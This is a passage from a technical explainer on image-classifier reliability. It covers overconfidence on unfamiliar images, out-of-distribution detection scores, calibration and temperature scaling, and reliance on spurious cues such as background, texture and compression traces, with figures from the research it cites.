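For the dog this is 3 - 3.14 = -0.14, and for the horse it is -6 + 5.83 = -0.17. The log of the confidence is thus the difference between the other two scores. The subtraction removes the overall level of the logits, which is all that separates the horse from the dog in this example.

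The example favours the maximum logit and the energy score because the horse's logits are low. Training doesn't guarantee that they will be, because the training images included no horses, and cross-entropy loss doesn't depend on the overall level of the logits even for the images that were included. The horse could equally have had logits of 4, 3 and 6. Its confidence would still be 0.84, but its maximum logit would be twice the dog's, and any threshold on the maximum logit or the energy score that accepted the dog would also accept the horse.

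Unfamiliar images tend to have smaller feature vectors than familiar ones, as Vaze, Han and colleagues note in *Open-Set Recognition* (2022). They therefore recommend the maximum logit, because softmax removes much of the information about the size of the features. The size difference is only a tendency observed in trained networks, so any particular image can be an exception.

### High confidence far from the training images

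Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) that the confidence of ReLU networks approaches 1 on inputs that are extreme enough, whatever those inputs show. ReLU, which AlexNet and most later convolutional networks use, replaces negative numbers with zero. The theorem covers networks that combine ReLU with convolutional or fully connected layers, pooling, and the shortcuts between layers found in ResNets.

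Take almost any input $x$ and multiply all its values by a number $\alpha$. As $\alpha$ grows, the softmax probability of some class $k$ approaches 1:

$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty} \frac{e^{z_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(\alpha x)}} = 1.$$

The proof depends on the fact that a ReLU network is piecewise linear. Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero, and as long as none of them switches, every logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. The switching points divide the space of inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Increasing $\alpha$ moves the input along a straight line away from zero. Since the regions are convex, a line that has left one can't enter it again, so after a finite number of crossings it stays in its last region for good. There, each logit has the form

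$$z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k,$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ no longer change. The class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ pulls ahead of the others at a constant rate, and softmax turns the growing lead into a probability near 1. If the rates are 0.2 for dog, 0.1 for cat and 0.3 for golf cart and the constants are zero, the probability of "golf cart" is 0.67 at $\alpha = 10$ and 0.99995 at $\alpha = 100$.

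The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights $v_k$ in the last region, because such classes could stay tied. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition for a trained network. "Almost any" excludes only the rare directions in which two different weight vectors happen to give the same rate. The theorem does not cover vision transformers, because attention multiplies quantities computed from the image by one another and so is not piecewise linear.

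The theorem also applies less directly to photographs than the paper's title might suggest, because pixel values have a maximum and a real image can't be scaled without limit. Hein and colleagues measured how far they had to scale up random noise before networks trained on four datasets of small images were 99.9 per cent confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and between 8 and 28 for the other three. When they clipped the scaled noise back to the permitted range, between 98.7 and 99.9 per cent of the images still received a confidence above 95 per cent. These images are valid but odd, because at a factor of 8 about seven eighths of the values are clipped to the maximum.

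The proof also concerns only the gaps between logits. All the logits may fall as $\alpha$ grows, as long as one falls more slowly than the rest. A threshold on the maximum logit would then reject the input, which a threshold on confidence could not do.

Hein and colleagues also proved that other classifiers, whose logits are sums of terms that shrink with distance from each training image, give all classes nearly equal probability far from those images. Padhy and colleagues used a similar idea when they obtained closed regions by scoring classes by distance.

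### How well confidence detects unfamiliar images

Confidence can be far too high on unfamiliar images and still be useful, provided it is usually higher on familiar ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen familiar image scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. AUROC is 50 per cent for random scores and 100 per cent for perfect separation.

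A digit classifier had an average confidence of 91 per cent on random noise. Most real digits scored even higher, so the AUROC for telling digits from noise by confidence was 90 per cent. On printed letters, the average confidence was 92 per cent and the AUROC was 85 per cent. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, the AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes was 95 per cent.

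Confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones on the ordinary test images, with AUROCs of 97 per cent for digits, 93 for CIFAR-10 and 87 for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. So you can't tell from low confidence alone whether an image shows an unclear dog or a horse. This may not matter if the program passes every low-confidence image to a person.

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, improved on the baseline by rescaling the logits and slightly altering each image to raise the model's confidence. The alteration raises confidence more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. In one test, with the threshold set to accept 95 per cent of familiar images, the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted fell from 34.7 to 4.3 per cent.

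In many of these tests the unfamiliar images come from a different dataset, so a detector can succeed by responding to differences in style or image quality. Vaze and colleagues built harder tests from the full ImageNet. They tested networks trained on ImageNet-1k with photographs from 1,000 other classes, chosen by their distance from the familiar ones in WordNet. With the maximum logit as the score, a ResNet-50 had an AUROC of 78.7 per cent on the more distant classes and 72.8 per cent on the closer ones. This means that on the closer classes, an unfamiliar image scored higher than a familiar one in about 27 of every 100 random pairs.

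The number of unfamiliar classes mattered much less than how similar they were. Geng and colleagues measure how open a task is by

$$O = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2\,C_{\text{train}}}{C_{\text{train}} + C_{\text{test}}}},$$

where $C_{\text{train}}$ and $C_{\text{test}}$ are the numbers of classes in training and testing. With 1,000 training classes, going from 1,000 to 10,000 unfamiliar classes raises $O$ from 0.18 to 0.59. When Vaze and colleagues made this change with randomly chosen classes, performance fell by only about 0.6 points, whereas switching from distant to similar classes cost five to six.

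They also found that networks with higher ordinary accuracy were better at rejecting unfamiliar classes. Across small datasets, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.95, though some of this must reflect that some datasets are harder in both respects. The comparison on ImageNet avoids that problem, and there the correlation across many designs was 0.88 for similar classes and 0.63 for distant ones. Among five ResNets of different depths, it was at least 0.99.

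This link had made some specialised methods look better than they were. On a reduced ImageNet with 20 familiar classes, earlier work reported an AUROC of 57.7 per cent for plain confidence and 79.3 for the best specialised method. When Vaze and colleagues trained the plain network for longer, with more varied images and other standard improvements, plain confidence reached 82.7 per cent, and using the maximum logit instead added only 0.3 points.

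AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, but anyone who uses a detector has to choose one. In *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024) therefore measured what share of familiar images a ResNet-50 accepted and classified correctly when the threshold accepted a fixed share of unfamiliar ones. On their hardest test, whose unfamiliar classes resembled the familiar ones, the maximum logit had a higher AUROC than confidence (83.6 against 80.1 per cent). But when 10 per cent of the unfamiliar images were accepted, fewer familiar images were accepted and classified correctly with the maximum logit than with confidence (51.9 against 54.0 per cent).

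Stricter thresholds also reject more images of the classes the model knows. Bisgin and colleagues tried 15 combinations of training method and score. When the threshold let through only 1 per cent of the unfamiliar images in the hardest test, no combination correctly classified more than 29.4 per cent of the familiar images, compared with about 77 per cent without a threshold.

### Adding a "none of these" class

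One remedy is to add a fourth class, "other". Fixing its logit at 0 only puts a threshold on the energy score. The horse with logits of -8, -9 and -6 is then classified as "other" with a probability of 0.997, and the dog is still classified as a dog, with 0.83. But the horse with logits of 4, 3 and 6 would get a probability of only 0.002 for "other".

Builders therefore usually train the extra "other" class on examples. Geng and colleagues distinguish known unknowns, which are outside the list but appear in training as examples of "other", from unknown unknowns, which do not appear in training at all. If the examples include horses but not cows, horses are known unknowns and cows are still unknown unknowns. Warden notes that the builder has to choose which pictures to include from an almost limitless range, how many of each kind to use, and what share of the training set they should make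 up. Adding a dog breed to "other" that looks nearly identical to a listed breed will also make the model label many images of the listed breed as "other".

Bisgin and colleagues measured how far the benefit extends beyond the training examples. They compared three ways of training a ResNet-50 on part of ImageNet: on the listed classes only, with an extra class for outside images, and with equal targets. The equal-targets method trains the network to give every listed class the same probability on outside images, so with three classes the target for a horse is one third each. For the horse in the example, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is -0.22 for dog, -0.29 for cat and 0.51 for golf cart, so training lowers the golf-cart logit and raises the other two.

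The table gives the percentage of familiar images that each network accepted and classified correctly when the confidence threshold let through 10 per cent of the outside images. "Seen" images are new photographs of outside classes that the two special methods used in training. "Unseen" images show classes that none of the networks was trained on.

| Familiar classes | Outside classes | Familiar only | Extra class | Equal targets |
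|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | seen: other four-legged animals | 44.1 | 61.9 | 68.4 |
| dogs | unseen: devices, vehicles, food | 55.0 | 54.7 | 66.7 |
| some hunting dogs | seen: other hunting dogs | 33.9 | 46.8 | 60.6 |
| some hunting dogs | unseen: other four-legged animals | 44.0 | 39.7 | 47.6 |
| mixed | seen: similar classes | 43.3 | 55.8 | 65.6 |
| mixed | unseen: similar classes | 54.0 | 54.9 | 56.8 |

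The extra class raised the figure by 12 to 18 points on the kinds of image it was trained on. On unseen classes, it barely changed the figure in two tests and lowered it in the third. Equal targets did better throughout, but the gain was under three points on unseen classes that resembled the familiar ones. Bisgin and colleagues suggest that an extra class works less well because it forces all outside images into one part of the feature space, even though those images may have nothing in common. Their comparison of the two methods is not quite fair, because they gave outside images less weight when training the extra class, to stop this large class from dominating, but full weight when training with equal targets.

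Hein and colleagues had found a similar limit when they trained networks to give every class equal probability on random noise. A CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on noise fell from 82.5 to 10.0 per cent, the lowest possible with ten classes. Its confidence on photographs of house numbers also fell, from 80.0 to 32.7 per cent. But its confidence on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like those of CIFAR-10, barely changed, from 76.4 to 76.1 per cent.

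In a product, it can be easier to control which images reach the classifier. Warden suggests on-screen instructions about what to photograph, and a separate model that checks each image first. In the plant app, this model would only have to distinguish leaves from other things, and a photo of a keyboard would produce an error message instead of a diagnosis. The checking model would still have to handle unfamiliar images, but those images differ more from leaves than one leaf disease differs from another.

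### Calibration error

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the images on which its confidence is 0.8, it should be right on 80 per cent. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts test images into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\big|,$$

where $B_m$ is a bin, $n$ is the number of images, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence in the bin. Suppose a classifier has a confidence of 0.9 on 100 photographs and is right on 80 of them, and has a confidence of 0.6 on another 100 and is right on 63. The gaps are 10 and 3 percentage points, the two bins are equally large, and the calibration error is 6.5 per cent.

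A well-calibrated classifier can still be inaccurate. If a third of the images show dogs, a third show cats and a third show golf carts, a program that always answers "dog" with a confidence of one third has a calibration error of zero.

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) describes two sources of error in the measure. Overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin can cancel out, which makes the result too low. Chance makes it too high, because even a perfectly calibrated classifier won't be right on exactly the expected number of images in each bin. With 400 images per bin, as in the paper's ImageNet tests, chance alone produces an average gap of about 2 points where accuracy is 50 per cent and 0.9 points where it is 95 per cent. This smaller error favours accurate models, and Minderer and colleagues found that changing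 the number of bins could reverse the apparent relation between accuracy and calibration.

### Temperature scaling

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the accurate networks of the time were badly overconfident, and that a single number could correct most of this. In temperature scaling, the builder divides all logits by the same number $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax:

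$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The builder chooses the $T$ that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on validation images and leaves the network unchanged. A $T$ above 1 lowers confidence. With $T = 2$, the logits 3, 1 and -1 become 1.5, 0.5 and -0.5, and the probability of "dog" falls from 0.87 to 0.67. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

| Dataset | Network | Calibration error before | After |
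|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet, 5 layers | 4.9% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 layers | 16.5% | 1.3% |
| ImageNet-1k | ResNet, 152 layers | 5.5% | 1.9% |
| ImageNet-1k | DenseNet, 161 layers | 6.3% | 2.0% |

More flexible corrections did no better overall. One that mixed the logits of different classes raised the error of the 110-layer ResNet to 25.5 per cent, because it had so many parameters that it fitted chance patterns in a small validation set.

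Guo and colleagues linked overconfidence to larger networks, weaker weight decay and batch normalization, a step that rescales the numbers inside the network during training, but they did not claim to have proved that these were the causes. One plausible mechanism is that the logits keep growing after the network has stopped making errors on the training images. On CIFAR-100, they saw one network's test error fall from 29 to 27 per cent late in training while its loss on the test images got worse, because it was also becoming too confident.

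Minderer and colleagues tested 180 models, including some from 2020 and 2021, and found no general trend for more accurate networks to be worse calibrated, contrary to what many researchers had concluded. Vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, another design without convolutions, were among both the most accurate and the best calibrated models, before and after temperature scaling. Within most families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated on ordinary ImageNet images. The amount of training data made little difference. After temperature scaling, three versions of one ResNet trained on different amounts of data had calibration errors of 1.85, 1.82 and 1.85 per cent, although the largest training set was about 300 times the size of the smallest. Minderer and colleagues suspect that the network's design matters most, but they did not isolate which part of it.

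### Calibration on new and unfamiliar images

Guo and colleagues chose the temperature using images from the same source as the test images, so it may be wrong for images from other sources. PNASNet, for example, lost 10.7 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2. If its average confidence had stayed equal to its old accuracy, its calibration error on the new images would have been at least 10.7 per cent, because the average size of the gaps between confidence and accuracy can't be smaller than the gap between their averages.

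According to Minderer and colleagues, a 2019 comparison by Ovadia and others found that calibration gets worse as images differ more from the training images, and that methods that improve it on familiar images often fail to do so on others. In their own tests, Minderer and colleagues found that calibration also got worse at the higher strengths of damage in ImageNet-C, but more slowly for vision transformers and MLP-Mixer. In most families, the larger models were now better calibrated than the smaller ones. The models with the best combinations of accuracy and calibration on ImageNet also had the best combinations on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A.

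A more accurate model may be the better choice even if it is less well calibrated. Minderer and colleagues compared two ResNets in a setting where the program could decline to answer for a fixed penalty. One was 8 points more accurate, and the other had a calibration error 0.9 points lower. The more accurate network had a lower total penalty as long as the program declined no more than 70 per cent of the images.

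Confidence can also be wrong because some classes are more or less common in use than in training. Warden's example is an animal classifier that includes penguins and runs in the Amazon, where every "penguin" will presumably be a false alarm. If the new frequencies are known, the builder can correct for them by multiplying each probability by the ratio of its class's new frequency to its training frequency, then dividing each result by the sum of the results. Suppose the three classes were equally common in training, but the classifier now works in an animal shelter with 20 cats for every dog and every golf cart. Probabilities of 0.867 for dog, 0.117 for cat and 0.016 for golf cart then become 0.27, 0.73 and 0.005, and the answer changes from "dog" to "cat". The correction assumes that the original probabilities were calibrated and that the photographs within each class look the same as before.

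Neither this correction nor temperature scaling solves the horse problem. With $T = 2$, the classifier's confidence on the horse falls from 0.84 to 0.63, but its confidence on the dog falls to 0.67, so the two stay close. No temperature could calibrate the classifier on horses alone, because it is wrong on all of them and its confidence, the largest of three probabilities, is never below one third. Even a few horses affect overall calibration. If a classifier has a confidence of 0.85 on 900 photographs of listed classes and is right on 85 per cent of them, it is perfectly calibrated. Adding 100 horses with the same confidence lowers its accuracy to 76.5 per cent across the 1,000 photographs.

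## Predictions that rest on background, texture and other correlated cues

A classifier can label a photograph correctly by relying on something other than the object in it. Suppose that 95 per cent of golf-cart photographs and 10 per cent of cat photographs show grass. A classifier that labels every picture with grass "golf cart" and every other picture "cat" would be right on 95 per cent of the golf carts and 90 per cent of the cats, or 92.5 per cent of a test set with equal numbers of each. It would be wrong about every cat on a lawn and every golf cart in a garage, but ordinary test sets contain few such pictures because they come from the same source as the training images. In a town where 60 per cent of cat photographs show grass, its accuracy would drop to 67.5 per cent if nothing else changes.

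In the terms of Neuhaus and colleagues, grass is a correlated feature of golf carts if it often appears with them but can also appear without them. It becomes a spurious feature when the classifier uses it as evidence for "golf cart", and a harmful one when grass alone, with no golf cart in the picture, is enough to produce that answer. In the worst case, called shortcut learning, the network relies on the cue and never learns the object. (Many researchers use that term more loosely, for any reliance on such a cue.)

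Using context is not a mistake in itself, and people do it too. In the example, grass is 9.5 times as common in golf-cart photographs as in cat photographs, so it should shift the odds towards "golf cart" by that factor. If the fur and ears in a picture are 100 times as likely for a cat, and the two pieces of evidence are independent, the combined odds still favour the cat by about 10 to 1. A classifier that weighs grass this way correctly labels the cat on the lawn, and the grass helps it identify a blurred white shape on a fairway. But the calculation assumes that grass appears as often with each class in deployment as it did in training. It also assumes that every picture shows either a cat or a golf cart, so it gives "golf cart" a probability of 0.90 for an empty lawn.

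Training does little to make a network rely on the cart rather than the grass. Once grass alone is enough for the network to assign a high probability to the correct class in most golf-cart photographs, those photographs produce small gradients and contribute little to further learning, even if the network can't yet recognise the cart itself.

### Finding spurious features in ImageNet

Neuhaus and colleagues searched all 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k for harmful cues. They started from their regrouped feature contributions to each class's logit, which they computed for a ResNet-50 that had been through adversarial training, which makes a network less sensitive to tiny changes in the image. Each combination of contributions corresponds to a direction $v_l$ from principal component analysis, and the amount that it adds to the logit of image $x$ is

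$$\alpha_l(x) = \Big(\sum_j v_{lj}\Big)\; v_l \cdot \big(\psi(x) - \bar{\psi}\big),$$

where $\psi(x)$ is the image's list of 2,048 contributions and $\bar{\psi}$ is the average list for the class's training images. A direction often corresponds to a group of training images that have something in common. One of the hummingbird directions responds to bird feeders, which are visible in 15 per cent of that class's training images, with parts of a feeder in another 15 per cent.

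For each of the 128 directions with the most variance, a program altered a plain grey image to make $\alpha_l$ as large as possible. (With an ordinary network, the result would look like noise.) The team kept the ten directions whose generated images got the highest confidence for the class. For each direction, a researcher looked at the generated image, the five training photographs with the largest $\alpha_l$, and heat maps of the regions that contributed to $\alpha_l$. The researcher marked a direction as spurious if the generated image mainly showed something other than the class object, the photographs consistently contained that thing, and the heat maps highlighted mostly areas outside the class object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. A second person checked the 337 marked directions and accepted 322, in 230 classes.

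To find out whether the cues were harmful, Neuhaus and colleagues looked for real photographs with the cue but without the object. They sorted nine million images from OpenImages, a public collection, by $\alpha_l$ and examined the top results. Four networks, three of them trained in the ordinary way, classified bird feeders and red flowers as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars, and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. The networks also classified some pictures of bees on a bird feeder as hummingbirds, although "bee" is one of the classes. They classified many fountains as fireboats, because jets of water appear in photographs of both but are more common in those of fireboats.

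Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the training set causes these errors, since networks of different designs share them. The way they chose photographs favours this conclusion somewhat, because for these demonstrations they kept only those on which all four networks made the same error. Still, they found at least 77 such photographs for each class they examined this way, which would be hard to explain if each network had learned its own accidental cues.

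An earlier project, Singla and Feizi's Salient ImageNet, found more spurious features, 630 in 357 classes. Its standard was looser, since a cue could count even if it was too weak to produce the answer alone. For each class, Singla and Feizi took the five individual units that contribute most on average, and five people voted on whether each unit responded to the object or to something else. This method missed the bird feeder because the top five units for "hummingbird" all respond to similar pictures. Hard ImageNet, a 2022 follow-up, outlines the objects in 15 classes with especially strong cues. It attributes the strength of those cues to the objects being small and off-centre.

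### Scores by type of training, and a repair

Spurious ImageNet, the test set that Neuhaus and colleagues built from their results, has 75 photographs for each of 100 cues. Each photograph shows the cue without the object, and at least two of their four networks misclassified it. For each class, the AUROC measures how well a network's probability for that class separates real test images of the class from photographs with only the cue. The score is the average AUROC over the 100 classes, and a perfect score is 1. The last column gives the score after a repair called SpuFix.

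| Network | Training images | ImageNet accuracy | Score | After SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | ImageNet-1k | 57.4% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-1k | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-1k | 81.1% | 0.850 | 0.859 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet-1k | 87.1% | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ConvNeXt-L | full ImageNet, then ImageNet-1k | 87.0% | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| ViT-B | full ImageNet, then ImageNet-1k | 86.0% | 0.917 | 0.925 |
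| ViT-L (CLIP) | two billion captioned images | 88.2% | 0.912 | 0.914 |
| EVA | web images, partly masked | 89.8% | 0.919 | 0.925 |

Pretraining on the full ImageNet, which has roughly 21,000 classes, raised the score of both designs that appear twice. This is probably because it has separate classes for bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus, so the network learns to tell them apart from hummingbirds, flagpoles and koalas. But "flagpole" and "bookshop" remained strongly affected, and pretraining on two billion captioned images didn't raise the scores further. Even at a score of 0.92, a picture with only the cue ranks above a real example in 8 of 100 random pairs.

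The scores don't measure how often such errors occur in ordinary use, because the test consists of pictures on which networks had already failed. The test may also be harder for networks related to those used to select the pictures. ConvNeXt-B was used in the selection, which could partly explain why ConvNeXt-L scores below ViT-B when both are trained on ImageNet-1k, even though ConvNeXt-L is more accurate.

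SpuFix works without retraining. It subtracts a spurious direction's contribution from the class's logit whenever that contribution is positive:

$$z_k^{\text{new}}(x) = z_k(x) - \sum_{l \in S_k} \max\big(\alpha_l(x),\, 0\big),$$

where $S_k$ is the set of spurious directions for class $k$. Suppose a photograph of a cat on a lawn has logits of 0 for dog, 2 for cat and 3 for golf cart, and grass contributes 2 of the golf cart's 3. The classifier answers "golf cart" with a probability of 0.71. Without the contribution from grass, the golf-cart logit is 1, and the answer becomes "cat" with a probability of 0.67.

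To repair another network, Neuhaus and colleagues find the direction in its contributions that correlates most strongly with the original direction across the training images of the class. Accuracy hardly changes. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 loses 0.6 points, partly on images of classes such as "puck", where standard cropping often removes the object and leaves only the cue. The gains are also small for most of the other networks, and the repair covers only cues that somebody has already found.

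Multimodal large language models (MLLMs) make similar errors. In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) asked MLLMs whether a named object appeared in web photographs that an object detector had judged not to contain it. The 380 objects included the 100 classes of Spurious ImageNet. Across three models, the researchers found more than 950,000 photographs for which a model answered "yes", in more than 19,000 groups of similar pictures. The cues included obvious ones, such as mountainsides for "ptarmigan", a bird that lives there, and less obvious ones, such as beads for "leopard". In a sample checked by hand, 5.2 per cent of the photographs did contain the object and 7.8 per cent were unclear.

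When Augustin and colleagues showed these photographs to other models, Qwen2-VL gave a false "yes" to about 18 per cent on average and Llama 3.2 to 11 per cent. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports that the best of 15 models answered only 37.1 per cent of its multiple-choice questions correctly. The researchers built the questions from GPT-4o errors that they traced to spurious cues, which partly explains the low score.

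### Cropping and replacing the background

Removing the background seems a direct way to measure how much a model relies on it. Volkov and colleagues, who had drawn a box around each object for their new ImageNet labels, tested models on the contents of each box alone. On average, each of the 96,051 crops covers a third of its original picture. In the table, "widened crops" extend each box in all directions as far as possible without overlapping another box.

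| Model | Whole image | All tight crops | Largest object only | Widened crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.4% | 58.0% | 80.6% | 77.8% |
| DINOv3 | 87.8% | 55.4% | 78.5% | 74.4% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 88.3% | 63.7% | 79.6% | 76.7% |
| SigLIP2-g | 89.0% | 71.4% | 82.2% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 4 (MLLM) | 75.4% | 59.7% | 69.8% | 65.8% |

Volkov and colleagues conclude that supervised models drop by up to 33 points without the context of the scene. Much of that loss probably has other causes. Many of the boxes hold small objects, which blur when enlarged, and supervised models were trained on few tight crops, as Volkov and colleagues suggest earlier in the paper. The scoring also differs. Any valid class counts as correct on a whole image, so a model can be marked correct on a photograph of a fountain without identifying the sock in it, but the crop of the sock is scored separately.

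When each image is cropped once, from its largest object, EVA-02 loses 10.8 points instead of 33.5, and Gemma 4 loses 5.6 instead of 15.7. The widened crops keep 82 per cent of the picture on average, including most of the surroundings, yet EVA-02 still loses 13.6 points on them. The largest-object figures therefore give a better estimate of the effect of context, though they also reflect changes in scale and framing.

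Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, varied size and background separately. They cut out the box around each object, filled the hole with a program that invents plausible scenery, and pasted the object back at three sizes, either onto its own background or onto a randomly chosen one. A ResNet-50 with 76.1 per cent accuracy on ordinary images gave these results for objects at the centre:

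| Object's share of the picture | Own background | Random background |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 65.9% | 46.6% |
| 14% | 56.5% | 28.4% |
| 6% | 38.6% | 8.7% |

Accuracy falls 27 points from the top row to the bottom row as the object shrinks on its own background. Replacing the background lowers accuracy by 19 points for large objects and 30 for small ones, so the network relies on the background more when the object is small. A vision transformer with CLIP training showed the same pattern. The pasted rectangles look artificial, which probably lowers all the figures, but they appear in both columns.

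Fatima and colleagues also tested a network on backgrounds alone, with the object erased from each image. It still identified some classes particularly often, including snorkel, bobsled, volleyball and canoe.

A network may need very little of an image to classify it accurately. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021) masked 95 per cent of the pixels in CIFAR-10 images. Networks still classified the images with high confidence, although people could see nothing recognisable in what was left. The paper calls this overinterpretation. The remaining pixels contain patterns that correlate with the classes in both the training and the test images, so a network that relies on them can have high test accuracy.

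### Texture and shape

An object's own surface can also serve as a shortcut. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether convolutional networks recognise objects mainly by surface or by shape. They used style transfer, which redraws one picture with the textures of another, to make 1,280 images with conflicting cues, such as the shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among the answers that matched one of the two classes, they computed the share that followed shape:

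$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}.$$

When shape and texture indicated different classes, people followed the shape about 96 per cent of the time and a ResNet-50 about 22 per cent. When Geirhos and colleagues trained the same architecture on images with randomly exchanged textures, it followed the shape 81 per cent of the time. The preference for texture therefore depended on the training images and was not a fixed property of convolutional networks.

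Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raised three objections to the method. Style transfer copies colour and pieces of outline along with the texture, so a "texture" answer may depend on something else. It also spreads the texture over the background, so the texture class fills more of the image than the shape class. The people in the study answered by clicking on icons of object outlines, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

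Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time instead of making cues compete. They took 50 ImageNet photographs in each of 16 broad categories and altered them in four ways. Cutting a picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupts the overall outline, and using a 6-by-6 grid also breaks up local shapes, such as an ear or a wheel. A filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges reduces texture, and converting the picture to grey removes colour. Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

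| | Outline disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and that better training reduces this reliance. The second conclusion is well supported because the two ResNet-50s have the same design. However, modern training often includes cutting and pasting parts of images, which may prepare a network for shuffled pieces.

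The comparison between shape and texture is weaker, because the alterations were not equally strong. Burgert and colleagues found that the smoothing filter left about 52 per cent of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left about 18 per cent of the shape. Smoothing still reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by a fifth and people's by only 2 per cent, so this network depends on texture more than people do. Smoothing also reduced the network's accuracy slightly more than disrupting the outline did. Most of the photographs were ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence, which may favour the cues that network uses.

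The dispute is partly about terminology. Each piece of the 6-by-6 grid is 37 pixels wide, and some researchers would call the pattern within it local shape, while others would call it texture.

Geirhos's group has not yet published a reply in this dispute, but *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds to the criticism of both tests. When 88 people tried to identify the cues in Geirhos and colleagues' images, they agreed poorly on the textures. The standard measure of agreement, which is 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.29 for textures and 0.73 for shapes. Kim and colleagues also point out that shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't show how well a network recognises either cue. A network that identifies 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures has the same shape bias as one that identifies 80 and 20 per cent.

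Kim and colleagues built a test with separate images for shape and texture. For each image, it records how high the correct class ranks among all the network's classes. Texture's share of a ResNet-50's combined score was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the older test. However, they picked ten classes with distinctive shapes and ten with distinctive textures, and made sure that people and networks could recognise both kinds of image. A result near one half therefore shows that the network can use either cue when it is clear, but not which one it follows when they conflict.

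At least some recent vision transformers can use shape without the usual textures. In *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026), a simple classifier used the networks' features to separate objects from backgrounds. For several of the networks, it worked as well with randomized textures as with the original ones.

The useful cues also differ between types of image. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on other kinds of images, removing colour hurt performance most on several medical datasets. Smoothing out texture hurt it most on aerial and satellite images, where fields and housing estates appear largely as textures, so training a network to ignore texture would be a mistake for those images.

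### Traces of cameras and file compression

Some cues are invisible to people. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) studies the traces that cameras and software leave in pixel values. JPEG compression, for example, discards fine detail according to a quality setting. If photographs of golf carts tend to come from one website and photographs of cats from another, a model can use differences in compression to help tell the classes apart.

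In their main experiment, Stojnić and colleagues randomly assigned each ImageNet-1k class one of 22 compression settings. They recompressed every training image, using its class's setting with probability $p$ and a random setting otherwise, and trained ResNet-50s at several values of $p$. As $p$ rose, the settings became easier to predict from the network's features. Accuracy on the original validation images eventually fell, while accuracy on validation images recompressed in the same way as the training images rose. Resizing and camera make also became easier to predict from the features, although the experiment had not tied them to the classes.

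The association between class and compression setting is far weaker in the original datasets, at 0.047 in ImageNet-1k and 0.067 in the full ImageNet on a scale from 0 to 1. Networks trained on the full set were still more sensitive to these traces in all four designs that Stojnić and colleagues compared. Those networks differ in other ways, including the number of training images, so the controlled experiment is better evidence. If the association is the cause, training on a larger dataset can reduce a network's reliance on bird feeders and graffiti while increasing its reliance on compression traces.

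Randomly changing colours, blurring images and converting some to grey during training greatly reduced the sensitivity to compression and cameras, though the blurring somewhat reduced accuracy. In medical images, where colour often matters to the diagnosis, these changes could also remove useful evidence.

### Hospitals as a cue for disease

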